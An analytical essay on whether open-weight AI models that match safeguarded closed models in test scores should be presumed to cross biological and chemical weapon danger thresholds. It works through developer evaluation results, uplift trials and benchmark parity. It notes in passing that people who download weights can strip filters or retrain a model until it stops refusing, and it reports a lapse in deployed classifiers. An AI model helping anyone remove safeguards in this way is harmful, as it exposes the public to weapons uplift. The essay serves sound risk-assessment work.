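# Whether open-weight models that match safeguarded closed models should be presumed to cross the same danger thresholds

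## Two decisions of 2025 and the argument drawn from them

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on servers its developer controls, and people reach it only through a product or a programming interface. In 2025 two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, each put a closed model under stricter safeguards because they could not rule out that it would help a person with little training make a biological or chemical weapon. In the same months other developers published open-weight models with comparable scores on many tests, and no developer can enforce safeguards on a copy on someone else's computer. Arguing from this that the open models deserve the same danger classification as the closed ones requires more than comparable scores, and how much more depends on the exact conclusion.

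### Thresholds, safeguards and weights

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised to add stricter safeguards. The developer sets the threshold in advance and tests each new model against it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a policy of this kind in 2025. Most of these promises are voluntary, and the company that sets the threshold usually also runs the tests and interprets the results.

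Anthropic's policy sorts protections into numbered AI Safety Levels. Until May 2025 every Anthropic model ran under level 2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and some defence against opportunistic theft. Level 3, or ASL-3, has stricter protections against capable non-state attackers. Anthropic explains that it must move up a level if a model reaches the threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. A model can therefore end up under ASL-3 without anyone having found it dangerous.

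The protections are of two kinds. Deployment safeguards, the first kind, act on the running service. The main one in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is a set of classifiers, separate language models that check the main model's inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of harmful information. Anthropic also monitors use after the fact, rewards outsiders who report ways around the classifiers, and retrains the classifiers when someone finds a weakness. Biosecurity experts had told the company that most of a model's contribution to an attack would come through long, repeated assistance, so the safeguards aim to prevent that rather than the extraction of single facts that people could look up anyway.

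Security safeguards protect the weights, the numerical parameters that hold what the model learned in training. Anthropic describes more than 100 controls, including a cap on how fast data can leave its systems, which would make copying a large model take a conspicuously long time. These controls are needed because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the classifiers or monitoring.

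Publishing the weights gives everyone what those controls keep from thieves. People who download a model can delete the code that filters its answers, or train it further until it stops refusing, and Bengio and colleagues consider both much easier with an open-weight model than with a closed one. Nor can the developer take the release back. Hosting sites can remove their copies, which stops casual users, but copies on private machines remain. Against this stand real benefits. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and open weights let researchers and small companies study and adapt models that they could never have built. (Most open-weight models are not "open source" in the strict sense, since their developers keep back the training code and data.)

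A release from October 2026 shows how much safeguards can affect the test scores of equally capable models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI offers only to approved organisations, has the same weights as the company's general model, GPT-6 Astra. The two differ in what OpenAI lets them answer and in who may use them. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and scored 78.3%, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and scored 63.3%. Anyone who compared only the scores would have thought GPT-6 Astra considerably weaker. OpenAI corrects for this by also computing a score that counts every refusal as a right answer, which gives GPT-Rosalind-6 85.0%.

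The thresholds concern uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with other available resources. A model's test scores don't measure this directly. Measuring it properly would mean giving some people the model and others only, say, an internet connection, and comparing how far each group gets. Bengio and colleagues point out that this experiment is hard to run for weapons because of national security law, the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, and the danger of publishing the results. Researchers therefore rely on proxy evaluations, which are harmless tests used to estimate a dangerous ability that they cannot test directly. A proxy may be a set of exam questions or a safe laboratory procedure that is about as difficult as a dangerous one.

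### What Anthropic and OpenAI decided

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time and the first it released under ASL-3. The decision concerned the CBRN-3 threshold, named for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this threshold when it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or deploy such a weapon.

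Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections without announcing that Opus 4 had reached this point. It wrote that the model had clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on key evaluations, that it therefore "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3, and that it was still evaluating. It might remove the protections if it found they were not needed. The company also wanted to practise with the new safeguards before it was obliged to have them. A decision like this is a precautionary designation, in which the developer treats a model as over a threshold because it cannot exclude that possibility, without finding that the model is over. The opposite is a rule-out, in which the developer has strong enough evidence to conclude that a model is below the threshold. Anthropic had ruled out ASL-3 for Sonnet 3.7, and it did the same for Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model released with Opus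 4, judging that Sonnet 4's results did not approach the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. In June, its executives said they expected some successors of its reasoning model o3 to reach the High level in its own policy (Fortune, 2025). In July, it released ChatGPT agent, a relative of o3 that can browse the web, run code and do multi-step research, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI was equally open about its uncertainty, saying that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm and that it was taking "a precautionary approach".

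OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model's capability as High if the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. It defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and measures the help against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. "Severe harm" starts at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Once a model is High, OpenAI must have strong security for the weights, and must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model to outsiders. The next level, Critical, includes models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

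OpenAI soon treated GPT-5 Thinking the same way, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk under Google's separate framework, according to Bengio and colleagues. When OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, it still classified the model as High, after the adjusted scores passed the company's indicative marks for that level on three of four evaluations.

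The open-weight models came out around the same time. At the end of May 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-0528, an update of its reasoning model R1. In July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released the Thinking version of Qwen3. In August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Bengio and colleagues put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks.

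### Four premises

To get from the two decisions to a classification of, say, Kimi K2, one has to assume four things:

1. The reference model, that is, the closed model whose classification one borrows, is at or over a capability threshold.
2. The open-weight model is equally capable.
3. The tests that show this equality track the danger that the threshold describes.
4. A threshold set by one developer applies to another developer's model.

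If all four assumptions are true, it follows that the open-weight model is also at or over the threshold. But each assumption can be false while the others are true, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for the rest.

Anthropic and OpenAI both said they could not rule out that their reference models had crossed the danger threshold, but they declined to claim that the models had. An argument that starts from "Opus 4 crossed the line" therefore rests on a premise that Anthropic never asserted.

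"Equally capable" is also imprecise on its own. Two models have parity when they are equally capable within a stated margin, on stated tests, under stated conditions, and a claim of parity that omits any of these is hard to check. Bengio and colleagues write that DeepSeek's original R1 performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. Their figure for the gap between open and closed models uses an index that combines 39 benchmarks into one number. Two models can have the same score on such an index and still differ a lot in biology, particularly if one developer removed hazardous material from the training data. A difference in refusals can also be mistaken for a difference in ability, as the pair of OpenAI models with identical weights shows.

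Outscoring virologists on virology questions also doesn't establish that a model would help a novice much in practice, because the novice would still need equipment, controlled materials and manual skill. OpenAI gave a similar caveat for GPT-Rosalind-6, saying that its tests measure specific abilities and don't fully examine the capacity to cause biological harm.

The assumption that one company's threshold can stand in for another's gets less attention than the others, perhaps because the two thresholds sound alike. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold covers radiological and nuclear weapons and includes obtaining and deploying a weapon, while OpenAI's High threshold covers the creation of known biological and chemical threats. OpenAI sets its baseline at the tools of 2021, but the sentence in which Anthropic defines CBRN-3 gives no baseline year. Neither definition is precise about quantity. *OpenAI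 rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 revision, objects that High leaves open whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The companies also revise these documents. On 14 May 2025, the month Opus 4 was released, Anthropic amended its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to hold against sophisticated insiders. The amendment changed the protections and left the threshold unchanged, but it shows how much of what "ASL-3" means is one company's choice.

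### Three conclusions of different strength

People who say that open models "should count as ASL-3" may mean any of three things. The strongest claim is that the open-weight model crosses the threshold. A weaker one is that nobody can rule this out. The weakest is that someone must test the model before anyone calls it safe.

OpenAI's handling of a different danger shows that the two stronger claims differ. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then unreleased. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that the company had gathered more evidence, run additional evaluations and now believed that the model met the threshold. That further work could instead have led OpenAI to conclude that Astra fell below the threshold, a possibility Anthropic expressly left open for Opus 4.

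The three claims also lean on the four premises to very different degrees:

| Premise | The open model crosses the threshold | Crossing cannot be ruled out | Someone must test it before anyone calls it safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference model is at or over a threshold | Must be an actual finding | Enough that its developer could not exclude it | Enough that its developer took the possibility seriously |
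| The open model is equally capable | Must hold for the abilities the threshold concerns | Enough that nobody has shown a clear shortfall in those abilities | Rough similarity will do |
| The tests track the danger | A high score must mean real help to a novice | A low score must be reassuring | Not required |
| The threshold applies across developers | Required | Required, at least for a threshold of similar content | Not required |

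Suppose a model could not give a novice serious help without also doing well on a certain biology test. A low score would then show that the model is below the danger threshold. A high score would remove that reassurance, but it would be nearly useless as evidence that the model is over the threshold, because a model could do well on the test and still be unable to give serious help. Many existing tests are probably closer to this kind than to one that measures danger itself.

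Parity also supports the middle claim by removing an easy answer to it. "Cannot be ruled out" describes the state of the evidence, so it trivially fits every untested model, including weak ones. The developer of a weak model can answer that it performs too poorly to matter. Anthropic could say something like that about Sonnet 3.7, based on its results, but the developer of an open model that matches Opus 4 in the relevant abilities cannot. That developer may have other evidence, such as tests of what knowledge remained after it filtered the training data, or a serious but failed attempt to get dangerous help from the model. If that evidence is good, the middle claim fails, whatever the model's general benchmark scores.

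The demand for testing holds despite almost any weakness in the premises. If the existing tests track danger badly, that is a reason to develop better ones. If Anthropic's threshold fits a DeepSeek model poorly, DeepSeek or an outside evaluator can define a more suitable one. But the demand is a norm, so it can't follow from test scores alone. It also requires the assumption that whoever calls a model safe should provide some evidence. Bengio and colleagues take this view of open-weight releases. They say developers should evaluate the risks beforehand with the methods they use for closed models, and should test further because bad actors can fine-tune the model and remove its protections.

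### How Ryan Greenblatt put the inference

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, drew the inference in June 2025, shortly after Opus 4 came out. He relied on Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had the ability described in its threshold, and on results from the Virology Capabilities Test, which poses practical questions about laboratory work in virology. (OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the human experts at this kind of troubleshooting, a result that Bengio and colleagues cite.) He concluded that various other AI companies quite probably had models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, or would have them soon.

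That sounds close to the strongest of the three claims, but it is about a group of companies over a period of time, so it can be true without being true of any particular model. Greenblatt was much more careful about named models. He discussed three closed models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. All three had outperformed expert virologists on the test, which he considered the best public one, and no public test could show that the concern was unfounded. He therefore doubted that anyone could confidently rule out substantial help from them. He added that he was claiming only that they were quite plausibly over their developers' thresholds, not that they probably were, and he put the chance at perhaps 35% for o3 with its abilities properly drawn out.

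So he held the middle claim with some confidence and the strongest one at roughly one chance in three. Perfect parity would not improve on that figure. Let *p* be the probability that the reference model is over the threshold, *a* the probability that the open model is over if the reference model is, and *b* the probability that the open model is over if the reference model is not. Then

P(open model over) = *a* × *p* + *b* × (1 − *p*).

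If the two models are equal in every respect that matters, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the open model's probability is also *p*, and a reference model at 35% puts the open model at 35%. If parity is only approximate, with illustrative values of 0.8 for *a* and 0.05 for *b*, the result is about 31%. That falls far short of a finding, but it is far too high to ignore for a weapon that could kill thousands.

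Sonnet 4 is the awkward case on Greenblatt's list, because it beat the virologists but Anthropic had just concluded that it did not approach the threshold. Anthropic had evidence that the virology test does not provide, including sessions with expert testers and tasks in which the model had to work with tools. Greenblatt's complaint was partly that outsiders had no transparent test of their own to settle the matter. If Anthropic was right, a model can beat experts on this test and still be well below the threshold, so the same result from an open model is not much evidence that it crosses the threshold. But a company's private rule-out should not close the question for anyone else if Greenblatt's doubt was justified. The public evidence of mid-2025 is not enough to tell which of them was right, but it does make the strongest claim hard to support with the virology scores alone.

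Greenblatt did not classify any open-weight model, but he considered what would follow if one crossed the threshold. He expected such releases to cause many deaths, yet thought that people whose main worry is losing control of far more powerful AI should not campaign against them, because open models help safety research and public awareness. But he considered it unacceptable for a company to release such a model without effectively evaluating it for this risk and making a serious effort to reduce the risk. He wanted developers to at least remove virology data from the training of open models that could substantially help amateurs.

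## What "cannot rule out" establishes about the closed model

Anthropic and OpenAI never claimed that the reference model is at or over a threshold, which is the first premise, but they published many of the test results behind their decisions. Those results show why neither company could rule out that its model had reached a threshold, but they are far from enough to establish that it had.

### Three states, and what parity can carry over

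A developer that tests a model may find that it is over a threshold, rule this out, or be unable to do either. Anthropic groups its evaluations by which of the first two outcomes they can establish. A rule-out evaluation sets a bar that any dangerous model should clear, so a model that fails it probably lacks the ability in question. A rule-in evaluation sets a higher bar, requiring consistent, reliable performance on tasks that would be worrying in themselves. Rule-in evaluations are much harder to run because they typically involve trials with human participants, and most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out evaluations. A strong model can therefore clear most of the tests before anyone has run one that could show that it is over the threshold.

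In its documentation for a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic adds that clearing a rule-out bar is not the same as a rule-in. A rule-in result is not decisive either, because the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide based on all the evidence.

An open-weight model exactly as capable as Opus 4 in every way that matters is equally likely to be over the threshold, so that possibility cannot be ruled out for it either. A better comparison between the two models could not settle whether the open-weight model is over the threshold, because it is not known whether Opus 4 is.

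Under perfect parity, evidence about the open model is also evidence about Opus 4. If the open model's developer ran a large, well-designed trial and found that the model gave novices no meaningful help, the result would show that Opus 4 doesn't either, and Anthropic could lift its protections.

### The evidence on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2023. Although the threshold covers four kinds of weapon, the company concentrated on biology. It ran no chemical evaluations of its own and relied on a partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear and radiological risks. It also kept some of its marks and results confidential. The decision about Opus 4 was therefore mostly about biological weapons, and outsiders can check only part of it.

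The most direct measurement was a controlled trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Each group had eight to ten people. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric that covered the key steps.

The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, and the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%. Anthropic measures uplift by dividing the assisted score by the control score, which gives 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model, had reached 1.53 in an earlier round. Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk and that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable.

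Opus 4's result was on the acceptable side of the 2.8 threshold, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out ASL-3. With groups this small, that seems right. The averages for Opus 4 and the control group each have a margin of 13 points. If that margin describes the spread among participants, and each group had nine people, a rough calculation puts the 95% interval for the ratio between about 1.8 and 3.6. If it describes the uncertainty of the average, the interval is wider. Either way, the trial could not show that the true ratio was below 2.8.

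The trial also could not have shown that Opus 4 reached the ratio of 5. The control group scored 25%, and as *Claude 4 You*, a commentary on the release, points out, five times that is 125%. Anthropic gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative to the ratio. If that means the difference between the two groups' scores, it was also impossible to reach, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. If it means the assisted group's own score, that group fell 17 points short. Every participant's plan also contained critical failures, and Anthropic considers written plans a much weaker test than real attempts.

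Deloitte's biosecurity staff separately questioned the models for three days, using both the ordinary and helpful-only versions. Helpful-only versions do not refuse requests, and developers use them to measure what a model can do. The staff reported substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in certain parts of the process, but only some improvement from Sonnet 4. Both models kept making errors that would have stopped many real actors. In its report on the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic adds that some outside testers found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

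On the automated tests, the three Claude models compared as follows:

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in | 0.83 | 0.55 | Lower than Sonnet 4 |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 0.72 | 0.635 | Lower than Sonnet 4 |
| Questions on biological weapons (33) | Better than experts on 27 | 17 | 17 | 18 |
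| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above | Above |

The two long tasks required the model to use tools in a multi-step process that combined design work and laboratory protocols. Opus 4 passed the rule-in mark on the first task and scored between the marks on the second. Sonnet 4 scored between the marks on both. Yet Anthropic did not conclude that Opus 4 was over the threshold, and it ruled out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. It evidently weighed this test against the others, so its decisions can't be inferred from a single score.

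The two question sets hardly separated the models. Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor on the weapons questions, though Anthropic distrusts that result because people graded the answers. Ryan Greenblatt gave weight to o3's score on the Virology Capabilities Test, but even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts on it. Anthropic regards that test as saturated, meaning that scores are too high to distinguish models on the question that matters.

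Parity with Opus 4 supports the inference to an open model only if it holds on the tests where Opus 4 differed from the models Anthropic had cleared, which were the planning trial, the expert sessions and the long tasks. An open model that matches Opus 4 only on the virology questions also matches Sonnet 3.7 on them, and Anthropic had ruled out ASL-3 for Sonnet 3.7. For the planning trial, there was no open-model result to compare. A July 2025 table in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one such trial for Anthropic and none for the other six developers covered, including OpenAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai).

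### Where the figure of 1.82 comes from

Opus 4 also has a reported uplift of 1.82, which comes from a different trial than the 2.53. Anthropic published the results of that trial with Opus 4.5. The participants were experts with doctorates who had to work out a detailed laboratory protocol for a difficult virological task. Anthropic used the trial to assess the next level, ASL-4, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes.

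Experts with Opus 4 averaged 0.498 on the rubric, and those with Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.403, or 1.32 times their control group's average. Those with Opus 4.5 averaged 0.668, or 1.97 times their control group's average, just under the ratio of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as an important signal. Anthropic compared each group with its own controls because the Opus 4.5 participants and their controls had four days instead of two.

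The 1.82 figure therefore measures how much Opus 4 helped specialists, and it does not revise the 2.53 figure. Using it in an argument about novices would make the result look further from the 2.8 mark than it was.

### ChatGPT agent and o3

OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT agent using question sets, an outside assessment and expert opinions, but ran no controlled trial. Much of this evidence put the model close to o3, which OpenAI had rated below High.

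In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI attributed the decision to gradual gains. Its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and it believed that several recent gains together could take a model across the threshold, even though each might look minor in isolation.

The individual gains were minor. On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier models, and all of them, including GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%. On a test of obscure practical knowledge, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert's 63%, but none reached the 80% that experts achieved by consensus. ChatGPT agent scored highest of the models on 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but still below the median expert's 42%. OpenAI had earlier reported a score of 43% for o3 on that test, just above the median expert's.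 It then removed more of the cases in which a browsing model could have found the answer online, and o3's score fell below the median expert's. When scores are this close to the expert baseline, a change in how the developer cleans its data can determine whether a model is above or below it.

SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, found a clearer difference. It judged ChatGPT agent better than o3 on tasks that required collecting and comparing many sources, and roughly equal on other tasks. On ten questions that depended on thorough literature search, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio chose these questions partly because o3 usually got them wrong, which exaggerates the gap. But its testers also thought that ChatGPT agent's skill at retrieval gave it some new abilities that a malicious user would value.

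Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience considerably. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and critical judgement, and that even semi-experienced people could lose months of work to the model's mistakes. Because OpenAI's threshold concerns novices, these views support the High label less than the experts' enthusiasm for the model might suggest. However, the experts added that the real threat would come from a resourceful novice who persisted.

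With GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI also treated as High, the closeness to o3 is even easier to see, because SecureBio ran the same tests on both models. OpenAI published the scores, together with those of xAI's Grok 4 and of human experts who answered questions in their own fields:

| SecureBio test | GPT-5 Thinking | o3 | Grok 4 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | – | 22.6% |
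| The same, text questions only | 46.0% | 44.8% | 45.8% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 51.4% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 51.7% | 32.4% |
| World Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | 37.4% | – |

SecureBio also compared helpful-only versions of GPT-5 Thinking and o3 on longer tasks. They scored 0.825 and 0.830 on one task, and seemed broadly similar in hands-on testing.

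The same testers found that o3 and GPT-5 Thinking scored equally on the same tests, yet OpenAI classified only GPT-5 Thinking as High. If equal scores were enough to transfer a classification, both models would have the same label. An open model that matches both therefore gets no definite label from the comparison. Someone could reply that OpenAI should have treated o3 as High too, which would fit Greenblatt's doubts about it. That may be correct, but the argument rests entirely on the test results, not on OpenAI's designation.

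### Why developers designate early

Anthropic notes that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. A developer that requires a definite answer before strengthening its protections must either delay the release or release the model with weaker protections than it may need. A precautionary designation avoids both and leaves a margin for error.

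Other motives have less to do with the particular model. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided, partly for practice, to put its next most advanced model under stronger protections even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. GPT-5 Thinking was still on the cusp of High, but OpenAI treated it as High primarily to prepare for future updates that might be more capable.

A label that a developer chooses for such reasons is weak evidence about the model. In terms of probability, learning of the label should multiply the odds that the model is over the threshold by

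P(label | model over) / P(label | model not over).

If the developer would have applied the label in either case, this ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. For Opus 4 the ratio was probably somewhat higher, because Anthropic also cited the model's results, and strong enough results in the other direction might have changed its decision. For GPT-5 Thinking it can't have been much above 1. The planning trial and the expert sessions are better evidence of how dangerous these models were than the label, which mainly records what each company chose to do.

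Anthropic could also afford to be wrong, because its policy let it err on the side of caution and relax the protections later.

### What the same label costs an open developer

A developer of open-weight models can object that it lacks this freedom. A closed developer can easily take precautions by adding a filter to its own servers, but the same label might oblige an open developer to withhold its model. If so, the objection goes, it would be unfair to hold the open developer to a standard that the closed developer adopted because it was easy to meet.

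Let *p* be the probability that a model is over the threshold, *L* the harm that restrictions would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the restrictions. Restricting the model is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, so the break-even probability is *C* / *L*.

For Anthropic, *C* was fairly low. Anthropic explains that its tests suggested the classifiers would need only moderate extra computing, that it expected false alarms to affect a narrow range of traffic, and that it could exempt vetted users. If, for illustration, *C* is 1 and *L* is 100, restricting makes sense at any probability above 1%. An open developer may have to remove material from its training data and train again, or keep the weights private and give up most of the benefits of an open release. If that raises *C* to 20, restricting makes sense only above 20%. At a probability of 5%, the designation would then be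 sensible for the closed model but excessive for the open one, even if the two were equally capable.

But *L* also changes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the harm expected from a model by a factor for how the developer releases it. The factor is 1 for public API access and less than 1 for restricted access. For open weights it can exceed 1, because people can copy and retrain the model, remove its safety layers or build it into automated tools. The paper presents the multiplication as a simplifying assumption, and its factors are illustrative. In the example above, a factor of 2 would lower the open model's break-even probability from 20% to 10%, and a factor above 20 would lower it below the closed model's 1%.

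The difference in reversibility also counts against the objection. Anthropic can turn its safeguards back on after they have been off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the blocking classifiers did not run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026, while roughly 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges there. The episode is embarrassing for a company that had announced a higher standard of protection, but a company can close such a gap on systems it controls. An open developer can withhold a model now and publish it later, but it cannot withdraw a model it has already published.

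So an open developer has good reason to reject a rule that applies the consequences of Anthropic's label to its own model, but not to disregard the evidence Anthropic collected. If the two models match on the relevant abilities, the open model has the same *p*, and its developer still has to decide what to do at that probability, given its own costs and exposure.

### What happened to the designations

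Anthropic soon extended Opus 4's status to an updated model, Claude Opus 4.1, because the two were similar. According to the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Anthropic judged that the new model was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4 and that its policy therefore did not require a new round of evaluations. This is a loose precedent for reasoning from parity, set by a developer that takes thresholds seriously. But Anthropic had built both models and could test either one freely, and it was extending a precautionary status, which requires much less evidence than a finding that a model has crossed a threshold.

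Opus 4.5 scored 0.845 and 0.912 on the two long virology tasks, both above the rule-in mark. Anthropic concluded only that ASL-3 safeguards were appropriate. Its list of ASL-3 evaluations for this model no longer included the planning trial with novices, the test that had come closest to measuring what the threshold describes. Anthropic applied ASL-3 again to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026) for that model.

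Anthropic's documents from later in 2026 use a new name, CB-1, for the lower chemical and biological threshold, which concerns non-novel weapons. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that it treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. In September it deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5, a faster and cheaper model, on the same basis, according to its transparency pages (Anthropic, 2026), so a precaution that began with the company's most capable model now also applied to one in the middle of its range. The cautious phrase "treats as having" still describes how the company handles a model, and reading it as a test result would repeat the mistake that many could make about Opus 4.

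OpenAI's evidence seems to have become stronger. It cited a series of small gains for ChatGPT agent, but for GPT-Rosalind-6 it could cite scores above its indicative marks on most evaluations. Such scores don't prove that a model helps novices either, but the marks give outsiders a definite standard to compare an open model against.

In September 2026, WDBO, an American radio station, quoted Anthropic as saying that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were well below the threshold for meaningfully assisting a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. This looks like a withdrawal of the Opus 4 designation but should not be used as one, because it refers to a different, higher threshold. In the same passage, Anthropic said the safeguards on those models were mostly there to keep novices from content that might help them, which was the concern in May 2025.

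A developer in Anthropic's position has little reason to settle whether its model can help novices. It already has the safeguards, so a finding that the model can help them would hardly change how it runs the model, and the trial needed to reach that finding is expensive. New tests are more useful at the next threshold. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis, reports that Anthropic already treats several models as able to help novices and therefore focused its assessment of Mythos 5.1 on whether the model could replace or meaningfully accelerate expert researchers.

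OpenAI resolved its doubt about Astra's cyber abilities by running further evaluations. Open-weight developers have a greater need than Anthropic to find out whether their models can help novices in biology, because they cannot rely on safeguards while the question is unresolved.

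## When two models count as equally capable

Evidence about a closed model applies to an open one only if the two are equally capable, which is the second premise. People usually support it with one of two comparisons. Parity on a general index means that the models have similar combined scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Parity in one domain means that they do about equally well in a single field, such as biology or software engineering. Either kind of parity must also hold under equal conditions, with the same tools, the same amount of computation and no refusals from either model.

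### From a general index to a single domain

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a general index of AI capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the table behind its May 2026 analysis, Claude Opus 4 scores 143.4, DeepSeek's R1-0528 scores 142.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scores 145.6, so both open models look about as capable as Opus 4. But Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had cleared, scores 142.0, and Epoch's uncertainty interval for Opus 4 alone runs from 140.4 to 150.4. The index is too coarse to distinguish Opus 4 from Sonnet 3.7, so matching Opus 4 on it is hardly evidence that a model crosses the threshold.

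Scores by domain are more useful. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. CAISI reported these percentages of tasks solved:

| Domain | Benchmark | Kimi K2 Thinking | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CVE-Bench | 50.5 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| Cyber | Cybench | 40.0 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
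| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 56.2 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| Science and knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 89.3 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| Science and knowledge | MMMLU | 83.2 | 83.8 | 87.7 |
| Science and knowledge | GPQA | 83.8 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 93.1 | 82.2 | 91.8 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 84.3 | 66.7 | 91.9 |

Kimi K2 Thinking looks ahead of Opus 4, level with it or well behind, depending on which rows of this table are compared. It did best on questions with short answers and worst on the cyber and software tasks, where a model has to use tools over many steps. None of the eight benchmarks measures help with a biological weapon. GPQA comes closest because it includes graduate-level biology questions, but it mixes them with physics and chemistry.

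Test conditions matter most for the tasks with tools. In these tests, the model works inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. According to a textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab, performance depends on the scaffold as much as on the model. CAISI therefore runs every model in the same simple scaffold and caps how much text it may read and write. Developers don't have to do this when they report their own results. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi complained that Moonshot's scores for that later model all came from its maximum-effort setting, where it typically used far more text than its American rivals did in similar tests.

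Identical settings can also be unfair. CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt format that Z.ai supplies, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. So "equal conditions" can mean the same settings for every model or the best settings for each. The second meaning is more relevant to a danger threshold, because someone seeking dangerous help can try several settings and keep the one that works.

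### CAISI's scale

CAISI combines its benchmarks with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit a table of which models solved which tasks. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI scales these values so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, where the odds are P / (1 − P) and P is the probability of solving it.

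A lead of *D* points therefore multiplies the odds of success by 10^(*D*/400). For 100 points the factor is about 1.8. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so the stronger model's odds are 1.8 to 1 and it succeeds about 64% of the time. The same lead would raise a success rate of 90% only to 94%. Models that differ in ability can thus get almost the same score on an easy test, so similar scores above 90% are weak evidence that two models are equally capable.

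CAISI (2026) applied the method to DeepSeek V4 Pro in its evaluation of 1 May, using nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro scored 800 points, with a 95% margin of 28. The closed models in the comparison were GPT-5.4 mini at 749, Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula predicts a success rate of about 76% for Opus 4.6 and about 93% for GPT-5.5. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5 and was about eight months behind the best models available.

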